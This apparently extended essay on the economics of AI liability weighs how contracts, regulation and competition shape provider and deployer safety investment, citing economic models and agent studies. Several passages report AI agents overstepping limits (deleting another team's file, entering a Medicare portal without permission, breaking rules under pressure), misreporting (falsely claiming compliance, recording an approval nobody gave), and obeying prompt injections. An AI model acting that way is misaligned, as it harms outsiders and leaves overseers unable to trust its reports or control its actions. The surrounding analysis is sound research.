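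In Hua and Spier's model, a customer of type x gets a benefit of b₀ + bx and has an accident costing h with probability πx. The seller chooses π, and π** is the best level for society. If b is greater than π**h, riskier customers gain more from the product overall, and the seller disclaims all liability and makes the product too dangerous. If b is smaller, riskier customers gain less. The seller then profits from promising compensation, which acts as a discount for the customers who need the most persuading to buy, and the product is as safe as is best for society.

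A disclaimer is therefore most worrying when the customers at greatest risk also value the product most. That seems plausible for AI agents, since a business gains more from an agent that can move money than from one that can only answer questions. Hua and Spier say their analysis also applies to business buyers, whose losses may include property damage and lost profits.

But AI providers usually charge by use. If some customers lose more because they make more calls to the model, a slightly higher price per call collects more from them, and the provider can recover the cost of the fix. If they lose more because each call is more dangerous, pricing by use doesn't help. The retailer and the photograph company, for example, make the same number of calls but face very different risks.

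Competition between providers may not preserve their incentive to take precautions. Choi and Spier (2014), in *Should Consumers be Permitted to Waive Products Liability?*, study a competitive market in which buyers can't observe a seller's precautions. Each seller has a reason to promise lower damages and charge a lower price, because that attracts customers who expect few accidents. The lower damages then give the seller less reason to take precautions.

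In Hua and Spier's basic model, a seller that must by law compensate every loss in full chooses the right level of safety. When higher prices drive some customers away, the best level of compensation is lower. It was about a fifth of the harm in one simulation and zero in another, where safety cost 25% more. Market power is a reason to look closely at a disclaimer, but it doesn't show how much of the loss the provider should bear.

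### The case for leaving losses with deployers

Many economists would leave these contracts alone. Wehrt concludes from his review that the law need not intervene in warranties, partly because buyers and sellers often deal with each other repeatedly. A large deployer can test several models and move its business if one performs badly. It may also have enough bargaining power for Coase's argument to apply.

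Deployers also make many decisions that a provider can't see. Suppose the retailer considers raising the refund its agent can approve alone from $100 to $1,000. This would save $3,000 a year in staff time and add $8,000 to its expected losses. The retailer will leave the limit at $100 if it pays for its own losses, but will raise it if the provider covers them in full. The provider can't easily price this risk because the retailer can change it with one line of code.

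The best allocation also depends on how much the provider can reduce losses. If the fix saved each deployer $5,000 instead of $50,000, it would save $500,000 in total, less than its $1 million cost. If the deployers bore the losses, the yearly cost would still be $10.5 million. Making the provider fully liable would raise it to $12 million, because the deployers would drop their checks and the provider still wouldn't make the fix.

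These are good reasons to leave most of the loss with deployers, but weaker reasons to leave all of it there, because a deployer that bears 80% of its losses still saves $16,000 by running the $5,000 check. Shifting a small share of the loss reduces deployers' care only slightly and may give the provider enough reason to pay for the fix.

### A checklist for any clause

The questions below test whether a clause is likely to change anyone's care. The answer depends mainly on whether a party gets a large enough share of the saving to make it act. If the provider already gets enough through its prices, moving more of the loss to it will mostly change who pays. If it gets too little, the clause probably weakens prevention. The right-hand column applies the questions to the bad weekend and to a contract like Anthropic's, which contains no warranty about updates.

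| Question | Answer for the bad weekend |
|---|---|
| Who finally pays, after any cap, exclusion, indemnity or bankruptcy? | The retailer, which bears the whole $190,000 |
| What could each party have done to prevent the loss? | The provider could have tested the update, and the retailer could have set a daily refund limit |
| What share of the saving does each need before it will act? (Divide the cost of the precaution by what it saves everyone.) | The retailer needs very little, because the limit takes a few hours to program. The provider may also need little if one bad update affects thousands of customers |
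| What share does each get? | The retailer gets nearly all of its own saving. The provider gets only what it gains in price, reputation and avoided claims from outsiders |
| Can customers tell, before they pay, whether the provider took care? | Mostly not, since the contract promises no tests |
| Would protecting one party make it careless? | Full cover would weaken the retailer's reason to set a limit, but partial cover probably wouldn't |
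| Can the party that bears the loss afford it? | Probably for $190,000, but perhaps not for $5.0 million |
| Does any of the harm fall on people outside the contract? | Not for the refunds, but it would if the agent leaked addresses |
| Do the customers most likely to leave over price value the precaution as much as the others? | Probably not, because a company that tags photographs has little to lose from a bad update |

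## What models of the AI supply chain predict

A provider will make its AI safer if it gets a large enough share of what the extra safety saves everyone. That share depends on how the provider bargains with deployers and how deployers compete with each other. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) works out the share for a market with one provider and several competing deployers. In this model, only the deployers pay for accidents, as under most standard terms.

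### How deployers respond to the provider

Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies that use the same AI chatbot. The chatbot makes each agency cheaper to run, but it sometimes gives customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which damages the agency's reputation. The companies move in this order:

1. The provider decides how much to invest in safety.
2. Each deployer bargains with the provider over its fee.
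3. Each deployer decides how much safety training to add.
4. The deployers decide how much to sell, and compete for customers.

At each step, the companies know what happened earlier and try to maximise their own profit. A deployer's cost per sale, before the provider's fee, is:

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| c | The deployer's cost per sale, including the average cost of accidents |
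| a | What that cost would be if the AI had perfect safety training |
| b | The extra accident cost that more training can reduce |
| n | The provider's safety training data, plus one unit for the safety the AI already has |
| ρ | How well the provider's data carries over to the deployer's task, between 0 and 1 |
| k | The safety training data the deployer adds |
| β | How quickly more data reduces accidents |

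Each extra unit of data prevents fewer accidents than the one before. A deployer therefore adds data until the next unit would cost more than it saves, which gives:

k* = max(0, k_m − n^ρ)

Here k* is the amount of data the deployer adds, and k_m is the total it wants, whoever supplies it. k_m equals (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)), where λ is the deployer's price for a unit of data and A measures how much its profit falls when its costs rise. Deployers want more data in total when accidents cost more or data costs less.

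Suppose k_m is 20 and ρ is 0.5. The provider contributes n^ρ, so it contributes 8 when n is 64 and 25 when n is 625. Each deployer adds 12 in the first case and nothing in the second.

If the provider raised its contribution from 8 to 9, each deployer would cut its own from 12 to 11, and the finished products would be no safer. Until the provider's contribution reaches 20, its investment saves the deployers money but doesn't affect their customers' safety.

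### Why the provider may invest too little

Suppose 32 deployers use the AI, and a unit of data costs $1,000 whether the provider or a deployer contributes it. The deployers pay by subscription, which in Tsoy's model means a fixed fee on top of the cost of running the AI. Bargaining splits the gains equally between the provider and each deployer. Under Tsoy's formulas, the provider then contributes 8 units of data.

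The provider could raise its contribution from 8 to 16 by spending another $192,000. That would save each deployer $8,000, or $256,000 in total, so the extra spending would be worthwhile overall. But the provider would get back only half the saving, $128,000, in higher fees, so it stops at 8.

The deployers would gain by jointly paying the provider to do more, but each negotiates alone. This wastes $64,000 but doesn't make the products less safe, because the deployers fill the gap. If the provider had many more customers, it might contribute over 20 by itself. The deployers would then add nothing, so any shortfall in the provider's investment would make the finished products less safe.

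The provider's contribution also depends on the type of fee. It is only about 6 if the deployers sell fairly similar products and pay per token (a fragment of text). A per-token fee raises the cost of each sale, so a deployer that pays it loses business to its rivals. In this example, every $1 the provider gains costs the deployer about $1.30, which leaves less for the provider to bargain for. API customers usually pay by use, which gives the provider less reason to invest.

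Tsoy expects competing providers to lower fees without changing their safety investment, as long as switching is costly for deployers. Deployers that use a free open-weight AI lose the provider's extra safety training and have to supply nearly all 20 units themselves.

### What competition between deployers adds

A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and helps it take customers from its rivals. The agency gains from those customers, but its rivals lose by the same amount, so the industry's total profit doesn't change when customers switch. Competition therefore leads deployers to choose more safety than would maximise the industry's profit. In the example, with β at 1, they choose a safety level of 20, while the industry's profit would be highest at about 6.

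The products may still not be safe enough. If the calculation includes customers' gains from cheaper and more plentiful products, the best target rises to about 18, but this leaves out harm to customers that nobody compensates. Suppose more training could prevent some of that harm, and this preventable part is half as large as the preventable accident costs that deployers pay. Tsoy's formulas then give a best target of about 22, slightly above the market's 20.

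More competition can also reduce safety. As the number of deployers grows, each one sells less and gains less from preventing accidents, so k_m falls.

### What happens when the provider shares the liability

In an appendix, Tsoy considers a case where the provider pays for some accidents. If this only changes how the two companies split existing costs, neither company's investment or profit changes. Suppose the retailer expects to lose $9,500 a year to accidents and the provider agrees to pay half. The provider raises its fee by $4,750, and both companies take the same care as before.

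New liability, by contrast, can have two opposing effects on safety investment. If a law let people sue the provider over leaked addresses when previously nobody had to compensate them, the companies would gain more from preventing leaks and have more reason to invest in safety. But if some leaks would happen however well the companies trained the AI, the new liability would also make the business less profitable. Deployers would then sell less, leaving fewer accidents to prevent and less reason to invest.

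A deployer's margin is the gap between the most a customer would pay and the cost of serving that customer. Suppose the new liability raises preventable accident costs by 20%, and the unpreventable part takes 3% of this margin. The target then rises from 20 to about 21.6. If preventable costs instead rise by only 1%, the target falls to 19.8.

The harmful effect can't be very large in this model because Tsoy assumes that the AI saves deployers only a small part of their margin. Deployers would stop using the AI if the new liability cost them more than the AI saved. The model gives little support to the argument that provider liability makes products much less safe, but it shows how liability could slow adoption.

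### The assumptions behind the unchanged investment

Tsoy finds that splitting existing liability changes nothing, because the companies in that version of the model bargain over the deployer's safety training as well as the fee. A provider that takes on half the losses can insist that the deployer keep its target at 20.

If the provider and deployer could agree only on a price, two-sided moral hazard would again reduce safety. A deployer that paid half its preventable accident costs would lower its target to about 14. The provider would still contribute 8, so total safety would fall from 20 to about 14.

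Real contracts fall between these cases. Usage policies require some care from deployers, but Anthropic's sets no limit on the refunds an agent can give. A promise to pay half the retailer's losses would therefore be much safer if it included one.

In Tsoy's model, companies can also always pay what they owe. If a deployer is judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay the damages it owes, making the provider pay the shortfall creates new liability instead of dividing existing liability. Providers can be judgment-proof too, as Lawfare points out.

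Tsoy's formulas approximate each company's profit by also assuming that average accident costs are low compared with its margin, and Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks. The results are therefore a better guide to frequent, small losses, such as wrong refunds, than to an update that bankrupts several deployers at once.

### When deployers cannot see how reliable the AI is

In Tsoy's model, deployers know how safe the AI is before they agree to a fee. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) studies deployers who don't know this. In its model, a doctor asks an AI whether to perform a risky operation. The AI sometimes bases its answer on sound information, and otherwise does no better than a coin toss. The doctor can spend resources on checking, which catches some bad answers. The developer can invest in making the AI reliable more often, but the doctor can't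 see whether it has.

If only the doctor is liable for harm, she makes the right decisions about when to check and when to operate. But the developer invests nothing, because it doesn't pay for the harm and can't charge her for an improvement she can't see. If she could see the improvement, the developer would invest the right amount, even though it still wouldn't be liable. Zero investment is an extreme result, because the developer in this model sells only once and has no reputation to lose.

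Making the developer liable gives it a reason to invest, but the doctor may then check too little. De Chiara and colleagues find that the better liability rule depends on how reliable the AI already is. In their numerical example, the operation has a 30% chance of causing harm five times as large as its benefit to the doctor. Checking costs 5% of that benefit and catches 80% of the unsound answers.

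| How often the AI is already reliable | Better rule in the example |
|---|---|
| Below 14% | Neither, because the doctor shouldn't use the AI |
| 14% to about 65% | The doctor is liable, so she checks the answers |
| Above about 65% | The developer is liable, so it makes the AI more reliable |

The exact boundaries depend on the example's numbers, but the pattern is plausible. Human checking is most useful when the AI is often wrong and the checker can catch its mistakes. As the AI improves, checking prevents less harm, and further improvement by the developer may be worth more.

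The companies could also share liability, which gives the developer some reason to invest but weakens the doctor's reason to check the AI's answers. Alternatively, the developer could be liable only if the doctor checked. The doctor may then check answers that don't need it, just to avoid paying. Similarly, a contract that covered the retailer's losses only if a clerk had reviewed each refund could lead to many reviews that serve no purpose.

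Two other models concern medical AI. Chopard and Musy (2025), in *Optimal Liability Rules for Combined Human-AI Health Care Decisions*, study care by both producers and users, and include mixed rules under which only one side is strictly liable. Chan (2026), in *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, examines how courts assign liability from a record that the AI's developer can design. For example, a provider could have its agent log a routine warning before every refund, so that after a weekend of mistaken refunds the retailer would appear to have ignored 3,000 warnings.

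### How a weak safety rule can backfire

Governments can also require a minimum level of safety. In Tsoy's model, a minimum of 15 for the finished product changes nothing, because deployers already aim for 20. If the minimum is 24, the provider in the example still contributes 8 and each deployer adds 16. Requiring the provider to contribute 16 would leave the total at 20 but save the companies a combined $64,000. A mild rule does no harm, but a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market.

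*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) reaches a more worrying conclusion. In the simplest version of its model, the provider first raises the AI's safety to some level, and one deployer then raises it further. A safer product earns more revenue, which the companies split in proportions they set before either invests. Each company's cost rises with the square of its contribution, so doubling the contribution quadruples the cost.

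Suppose each point of safety brings in $10,000, which the provider and deployer share equally, and contributing x points costs a company $100 × x². Without a rule, each contributes 25 points, for a total of 50. The provider doesn't cut its contribution to zero, because the deployer would still add only 25 points and the provider's revenue would halve.

But if the law requires the finished product to reach at least 38 points, the provider can contribute nothing and rely on the deployer to do all the work. The table applies the formulas from Laufer and colleagues to several rules.

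| Rule | Provider contributes | Deployer adds | Final safety | Provider's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 | 50 | $187,500 | $187,500 |
| Finished product must reach 38 | 0 | 38 | 38 | $190,000 | $45,600 |
| Finished product must reach 49 | 0 | 49 | 49 | $245,000 | $4,900 |
| Finished product must reach 60 | 5 | 55 | 60 | $297,000 | About zero |
| Provider must reach 50, finished product 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 | $250,000 | $250,000 |

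With a minimum of 38, the provider saves $62,500 by contributing nothing and loses slightly less than that in revenue. The product ends up 24% less safe than without the rule. The deployer's profit falls sharply but stays positive, so the deployer remains in business. A minimum below 37.5 has no effect in this example, because the provider would lose more revenue than it saved by contributing nothing.

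Safety requirements on both the provider and the deployer can make both companies better off. Without them, each company ignores the revenue its safety work brings the other, so both do too little. A law that binds both gives each company an assurance that it couldn't get from the other's promise to do more.

In a revised version, Laufer and colleagues let the companies choose how well the AI performs as well as how safe it is. They prove that a weak rule, meaning one that requires no more safety than the companies would have reached anyway, can backfire in a broad range of cases. A safety minimum that applies only to the provider doesn't backfire.

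### Why the two models disagree

Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' cost assumptions and their simpler treatment of bargaining and competition. In Tsoy's model, deployers make up any shortfall by the provider even without a rule, so a weak rule gives the provider nothing new to exploit. In Laufer and colleagues' simple model, the deployer adds 25 points whatever the provider does, unless the legal minimum forces it to add more.

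The outcome also depends on when the companies agree on payment. In Tsoy's model, the provider invests before it bargains, so it gets a lower fee if it leaves more work to the deployers. In the other model, the provider secures half the revenue before it invests. Suppose the companies in the example above instead agreed on a fixed fee after the provider had invested, and split the remaining gains equally. The deployer would then keep all the revenue from each point it added, so it would add 50. The provider would still contribute 25, and no minimum below 75 would make the product less safe.

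Real contracts resemble both models. When a provider releases a new AI and then sets its price, deployers can try the AI before they agree to pay, as in Tsoy's model. When a provider updates an AI that deployers already use at an agreed price, the situation is closer to the one Laufer and colleagues describe. The danger of backfiring therefore seems greater for updates, like the one that caused the retailer's bad weekend. But the size of the effect is uncertain, because real providers usually charge for use rather than take a share of the deployer's revenue.

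Neither model estimates its effects from real companies' behaviour. In *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, published by Fast Company Middle East, Laufer writes that his model does not show whether policymakers should use liability, audits or taxes.

Making deployers liable doesn't necessarily backfire the way a minimum does. Suppose each extra point of safety saved the deployer $1,000 in damages. The deployer would add 30 points instead of 25, the provider would still contribute 25, and the product would reach 55. Liability gives the deployer a reason to improve the product however safe it already is, but it doesn't guarantee that the deployer will make up for a cut in the provider's contribution. Providers write usage policies, and a policy that requires human review is more like a minimum than like liability.

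## Finding which party can prevent which failure, and whether it does

Tsoy disagrees with Laufer and colleagues about how a provider and a deployer will share the work of making an agent safe, but both assume that either company can do some of it. Experiments with real agents support that assumption. Changing the model can greatly affect how often an agent misbehaves, and so can changing the deployer's safeguards while keeping the same model.

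### Five kinds of failure

The retailer's agent could tell a shopper that a discounted rug is returnable when it isn't. It could refund an order after reading a rule that forbids the refund. In an attack known as prompt injection, a stranger could hide a line in a supplier's product sheet telling any AI agent to send money, and the retailer's agent could obey it. The retailer could also give the agent access it doesn't need, or use it for a job it does badly, such as deciding whether a damaged heater is safe.

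| Failure | What the provider can do | What the deployer can do | What the provider can observe | What the deployer can observe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statements | Train the model to admit uncertainty, and test each update for accuracy | Give the agent current documents, and have staff check risky answers | Error rates on general questions, but rarely on the shop's own policies | Errors about its own policies, often only after a complaint |
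| Actions beyond instructions | Train the model to stop when a rule blocks the task | Enforce limits in the payment software | Behaviour in tests, and in any live traffic it can review | Every action in its own systems' logs |
| Obeying hostile text | Train the model against simulated attacks | Keep strangers' text away from tools that move money or data | Attack patterns across many customers | Which documents came from strangers |
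| Excessive permissions | Recommend narrow access in the documentation | Remove access that the job doesn't require | The tools the deployer connects, but often not what they unlock | Everything the agent can reach |
| Unsuitable use | Publish test results, and restrict risky uses | Test the agent on the real job before launch | The prompts, but often not what the business does with the answers | The job and who could get hurt, but not the model's untested weaknesses |

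Permissions are the easiest row to assign because the retailer decides what its agent can access, which makes it the least-cost avoider. False statements are harder to assign because the answer depends on which fact the model gets wrong. The retailer can best prevent errors about its own returns policy, while the provider is better placed to stop the model from misreading a manual the retailer supplied.

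The provider can't prevent some failures. Suppose the retailer's fraud team freezes a shopper's account but records the freeze in a system the agent can't open. The shopper asks for a refund, and the agent pays it. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes failures like this, in which the agent does what the user asked but breaks a company rule because it never saw the relevant facts. More training wouldn't help, because the provider can't train a model to know which accounts are currently frozen.

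*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues more broadly that training can't make a model's actions safe, because the text a model reads doesn't show what authority people have given it. The paper would instead put checks where an action can be compared with a known authority, such as in the retailer's payment software. This argument is convincing for the frozen account but too strong as a general rule, because agents also break rules they have just read, and some models do so far less often than others.

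### The same test on different models

The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. It includes a test of how often agents cheat, which ran 20 models through the same 25 scenarios. An agent cheats if it finds a shortcut that satisfies the checks on its work without doing the job properly, or if it crosses a boundary to get the job done. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

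| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Every model faced the same scenarios, so the range in cheating rates from 0.8% to 62.8% is good evidence that a provider has a lot of influence over this kind of failure. Rates also varied within a single company. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5, and Google's models ranged from 8.0% to 62.8%. The small gaps between the models that cheated least mean little, because the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, according to Faisal.

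The scores don't show why the models differ. A provider with a low score may have spent more on safety, or its model may be more capable and need fewer shortcuts. The scores also don't predict how often an agent will cheat in a shop, because Gray Swan designed the scenarios to detect cheating.

The results also don't measure how much deployers can prevent, because the test varied only the model and kept the deployer's part constant. The retailer's daily refund limit, for example, might have stopped most of the damage from the worst model in the table, or it might have made no difference to the best one.

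A low score for cheating doesn't guarantee a low score for other failures. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest against hostile text, although OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places for cheating. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents, mostly from sites popular with programmers. An AI classifier labelled 43% of them as overeagerness and only 6% as reward hacking, the technical term for this kind of cheating. Nobody has verified the reports, and the two projects may define the categories differently. But a retailer that chose its model by the cheating score alone could miss the failures that bother users most.

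### The same model with different safeguards

To measure the deployer's influence, researchers have to keep the model fixed and change what surrounds it. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) did this in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* with FORGE, a program that checks each action against written rules before the action takes effect. If an agent tries to cancel a booking that doesn't qualify, FORGE blocks the cancellation and returns the reason to the agent, and the model can't override the block.

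One of their tests resembles the retailer's situation. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro served simulated customers of an airline and a shop, both of which had long written policies on refunds, cancellations and payments. Every agent received the policies in its instructions, and FORGE also enforced them in half of the runs. Palumbo and colleagues used older models to test access to a drug database and resistance to hostile text.

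| Result | Without FORGE | With FORGE |
|---|---|---|
| Airline tasks completed correctly | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| Shop tasks completed correctly | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| Unauthorised uses of the drug database in 15 trials | 40 | 0 |
| Hostile-text attacks that succeeded | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| Ordinary tasks completed in the hostile-text test | 83.7% | 62.5% |

In customer service, the safeguard FORGE slightly improved the agents' work, because a blocked agent could often try again and get it right. Most of the gain came from tasks in which FORGE blocked at least one action. On the airline tasks where this happened, the success rate rose by 31 percentage points. However, Gemini did slightly worse on the airline tasks with FORGE.

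FORGE raised the average cost of running the models by less than 4% in these two tests. For a retailer that spends $60,000 a year on its model, that is less than $2,400, compared with an expected loss of $9,500 a year from weekends like the bad one. The retailer would also have to pay someone to turn its policies into precise rules. FORGE enforces only the rules it has, so without a refund limit it would have let all 3,000 refunds through.

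Protection against hostile text interfered much more with ordinary work, making the agents fail about a quarter of the tasks they would otherwise have completed. A simpler filter, which gave the agent only the tools that each request seemed to need, let through 3.1% of attacks but made the agent fail only about an eighth of those tasks. The retailer might therefore use strict checks for refunds and looser ones for questions about lamps. Neither would reliably protect the sister's address. The few attacks that still had an effect with FORGE worked through the agent's written reply, which the program didn't check in this test.

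Deployers can also make a model less safe. *AURA-Eval* (2026) took 86 cases in which an agent had behaved safely, removed the human oversight, and found the agent behaved unsafely in 45 of them. Some models that had not sent customers' personal data outside the company did so once the user had approved it in advance and left. A retailer might count that advance approval as the oversight its contract requires.

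Building a model into a product can weaken the provider's safety training too. According to *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), GPT-5.2 complied with 2% of plainly harmful requests on its own, but with 72% when it ran inside one drug-research agent. Other products had little effect on the safety of the models they used, and a few made them safer.

A safeguard that works with one model may be a poor choice for another. *RAIL Guard* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 took unsafe actions 2.4% of the time when a guardrail checked only its text, and 6.8% when the guardrail checked its actions in advance. Across all the models, however, the text check slightly increased unsafe financial transactions. The retailer therefore can't just copy another company's safeguards, and should retest its own whenever the provider updates the model.

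Whether the model or the deployer's set-up matters more depends on the task. For coding ability, *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) attributes about 68% of the variation between systems to the model and 24% to the software around it, but warns that the estimates are imprecise. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites a study of 750 tasks for physical agents in which the agent's design affected safety more than the choice of model. A contract that split every loss in the same proportion would fit neither result well.

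### When one company's care replaces the other's

The most useful experiment, *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), changes both parts. It placed agents in seven simulated organisations, including a shop and a payments company, with staff directories, internal documents and working tools. In each of the 97 scenarios, the agent couldn't finish its task without breaking a rule, so the right response was to stop and report. For example, a payment might need two signatures but have only one, with both approvers away.

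The researchers tested 12 open models, which anyone can download. Each scenario had one version in which the user stated the rule in the instructions and another in which the rule appeared only in a company document that the task pointed to. The models fell into two groups of six.

| Models | Broke the rule when the user stated it | Broke the rule when only a document stated it |
|---|---|---|
| Six weaker models | 1.5% to 17.0% | 50% to 66% |
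| Six stronger models | Below 6% | 0.5% to 6.2% |

A deployer using a weaker model can prevent many violations by stating rules directly instead of leaving them in documents. Google's Gemma 4 31B broke 1.5% of the rules that the user stated and 66.0% of those in documents. With a stronger model, stating the rules directly reduces violations by at most five percentage points. The provider can also prevent many violations by improving the model if the rules are in documents, but far fewer if the deployer has already stated them.

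This pattern resembles Tsoy's assumption that the provider and the deployer can each make up for what the other leaves undone. It also suggests that the provider will often be the least-cost avoider for this failure. The provider can train one model to respect company documents, whereas each deployer would have to find every relevant rule and repeat it. The users in the experiment also told the agent which items the rule covered, which would be hard for a retailer that has hundreds of rules and rarely knows in advance which order will cause trouble.

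Lee and colleagues also told some agents to finish the task, and sent them back to work when they stopped early. The average violation rate for rules in documents rose from 32.2% to 43.6%. Half of the additional violations, counting both kinds of rule, happened before any agent had been sent back, so a few sentences urging agents to finish were enough to increase violations. Deployers often write such sentences because they want tasks finished.

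Under this pressure, 98.3% of the violations of document rules came after the rule had appeared on the agent's screen. In 87 of 98 cases that the researchers examined more closely, the agent had written the rule down before acting. This suggests that agent safety isn't purely a matter of missing information. A provider can train a model to act on a rule it has read, and one of the 12 models, GLM 5.3, broke only 1.0% of the document rules even under pressure. The study didn't include Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's commercial models, so it can't show how well they would do.

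It also shows how easily a deployer can miss a violation. In one run, Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B recorded a finance chief's approval that nobody had given and then reported the approval as fact. In 12 of 20 violations examined, Gemma 4 26B falsely reported that it had followed the rules, while Qwen 3.8 27B did so in none of its ten. A retailer that reads only its agent's end-of-day summary could miss a weekend of violations. The payment system's log, which the retailer controls, would show them.

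Even specialists with full records miss some misbehaviour. Efroni (2026) notes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspection and AI judges can both be unreliable, and plants shortcuts in the tasks so that software can detect when an agent takes one. The UK's AI Security Institute uses an AI monitor to look for cheating, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the counts as lower bounds.

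### Two incidents in which the provider ran the agent

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it reached both public and non-public files. This happened because the agent went where it had no permission to go, OpenAI had run it in a way that let it reach outside systems, and the portal had a weakness that let it in without a password.

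OpenAI was also slow to notice. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it found the activity in mid-August, while reviewing earlier training and testing. OpenAI told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the event, and later accepted that it should have shared its first findings sooner.

The other case involves several cybersecurity tests at Anthropic. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*, mention that agents from both Anthropic and OpenAI had broken into real companies from supposedly secure internal environments. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the company had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The models discounted signs that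 their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

A correct configuration would have prevented the break-ins even with a reckless model, and a more careful model would probably have stopped despite the misconfiguration. It therefore makes little sense to ask what percentage of the harm the misconfiguration caused. It is more useful to ask which precaution costs less. Checking the connection is surely cheaper for one company's test network, but training the model to stop may be the better investment when the model has thousands of deployers, some of whom will always configure something wrongly.

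Both incidents are limited as evidence about contracts because the provider ran the agent itself. It trained the model and also made the decisions about access and monitoring that a deployer would normally make. It had no deployer whose indemnity could cover the loss, yet it still took too little care. Contract terms therefore can't fully explain weak precautions, although most of the harm fell on outsiders, who would have to rely on compensation law to recover anything.

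*Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) describes a UK safety evaluation in which agents built on the two companies' models took unauthorised actions online. The companies provided the models, and the evaluators made the decisions a deployer would make. Because the evaluators were looking for dangerous behaviour, their choices are a poor guide to how a retailer would set up an agent for refunds.

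### Why providers invest anyway

Providers spend money on safety that their standard contracts don't require. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) described a model that OpenAI had trained to attack its other models, so that the company could find and fix weaknesses before wider release. A retailer that lost money because hostile text misled an OpenAI model would probably recover nothing under OpenAI's warranty.

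Part of the reason is that safety and quality overlap. An agent that cheats on a task hasn't done it, and businesses that notice won't keep paying for the agent. The provider therefore has a good reason to fix failures that customers can see. It has less reason to fix an agent that breaks a rule, finishes the job and reports that all went well, because the customer may be pleased with the result.

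Reputation works in a similar way. The Medicare breach brought public criticism from Australia's prime minister, but a small retailer's $150,000 of wrong refunds would probably never make the news. Public tests can help by giving buyers a score to compare for behaviour they can't observe. In the example with 100 deployers, enough of them might pay extra for the provider's fix if an independent score showed the improvement.

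Gray Swan's tracker is a promising start. The company keeps the test questions private, which makes it harder for a provider to train a model to pass them. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, which is a potential conflict of interest, though it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on such conflicts. But a score helps only with the failures it measures, and providers may neglect the rest.

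Governments have added rules for providers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) summarises the three state laws below, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, covers the Illinois audits. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports the White House deadlines.

| Rule | Main demands on large AI developers | Timing |
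|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, and report incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits | From the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |
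| White House accord (voluntary) | Six companies form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors | By 31 December 2026 |

These rules mostly concern severe risks and public disclosure. None of the demands in the table requires a provider to check whether an update makes an agent approve bad refunds. The rules could still help the retailer indirectly if a provider built a stronger testing team to satisfy an auditor and then also used it to test ordinary updates.

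Audits are probably the most valuable of these demands, because an auditor can look at testing that customers never see. Their value depends largely on what the auditors have to check, and under the accord the minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, a month after the companies have to hire their auditors. The disclosure deadlines may have narrower effects. OpenAI took about four weeks to tell Australia what it had found, longer than either California's or New York's limit. But those limits apply only to certain serious incidents, and a report to a US state wouldn't necessarily reach the victim.

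### Signs that they invest too little

A high failure rate doesn't prove that a provider has underinvested, because a fix can cost more than it saves. Gray Swan's scores don't show what it would cost to improve the worst models.

A better sign is progress on the problems people measure and neglect of those they don't. *RAIL Guard* found that GPT-5.3 produced harmful content less often than GPT-5.2, with the rate falling from 17.0% to 9.4%, but its rate of unsafe actions roughly doubled, from 8.0% to 16.8%. The paper suggests that OpenAI's optimisation for coding agents made the model more likely to act in general. A retailer that checked only the content scores would have seen an improvement and missed the increase in unsafe actions.

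Cheap precautions that a company skipped are stronger evidence still. Checking whether a test network can reach the internet costs very little compared with the damage from breaking into another company's systems. A review of OpenAI's test records in June could have revealed the Medicare access two months earlier. Preventing these failures didn't require a scientific breakthrough, and in both cases the people at risk were outsiders with no say in the provider's budget. This fits the economic prediction that companies take too little care when others bear the loss, but it also fits simpler explanations, such as haste or an honest mistake.

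### Whether contract terms change safety spending

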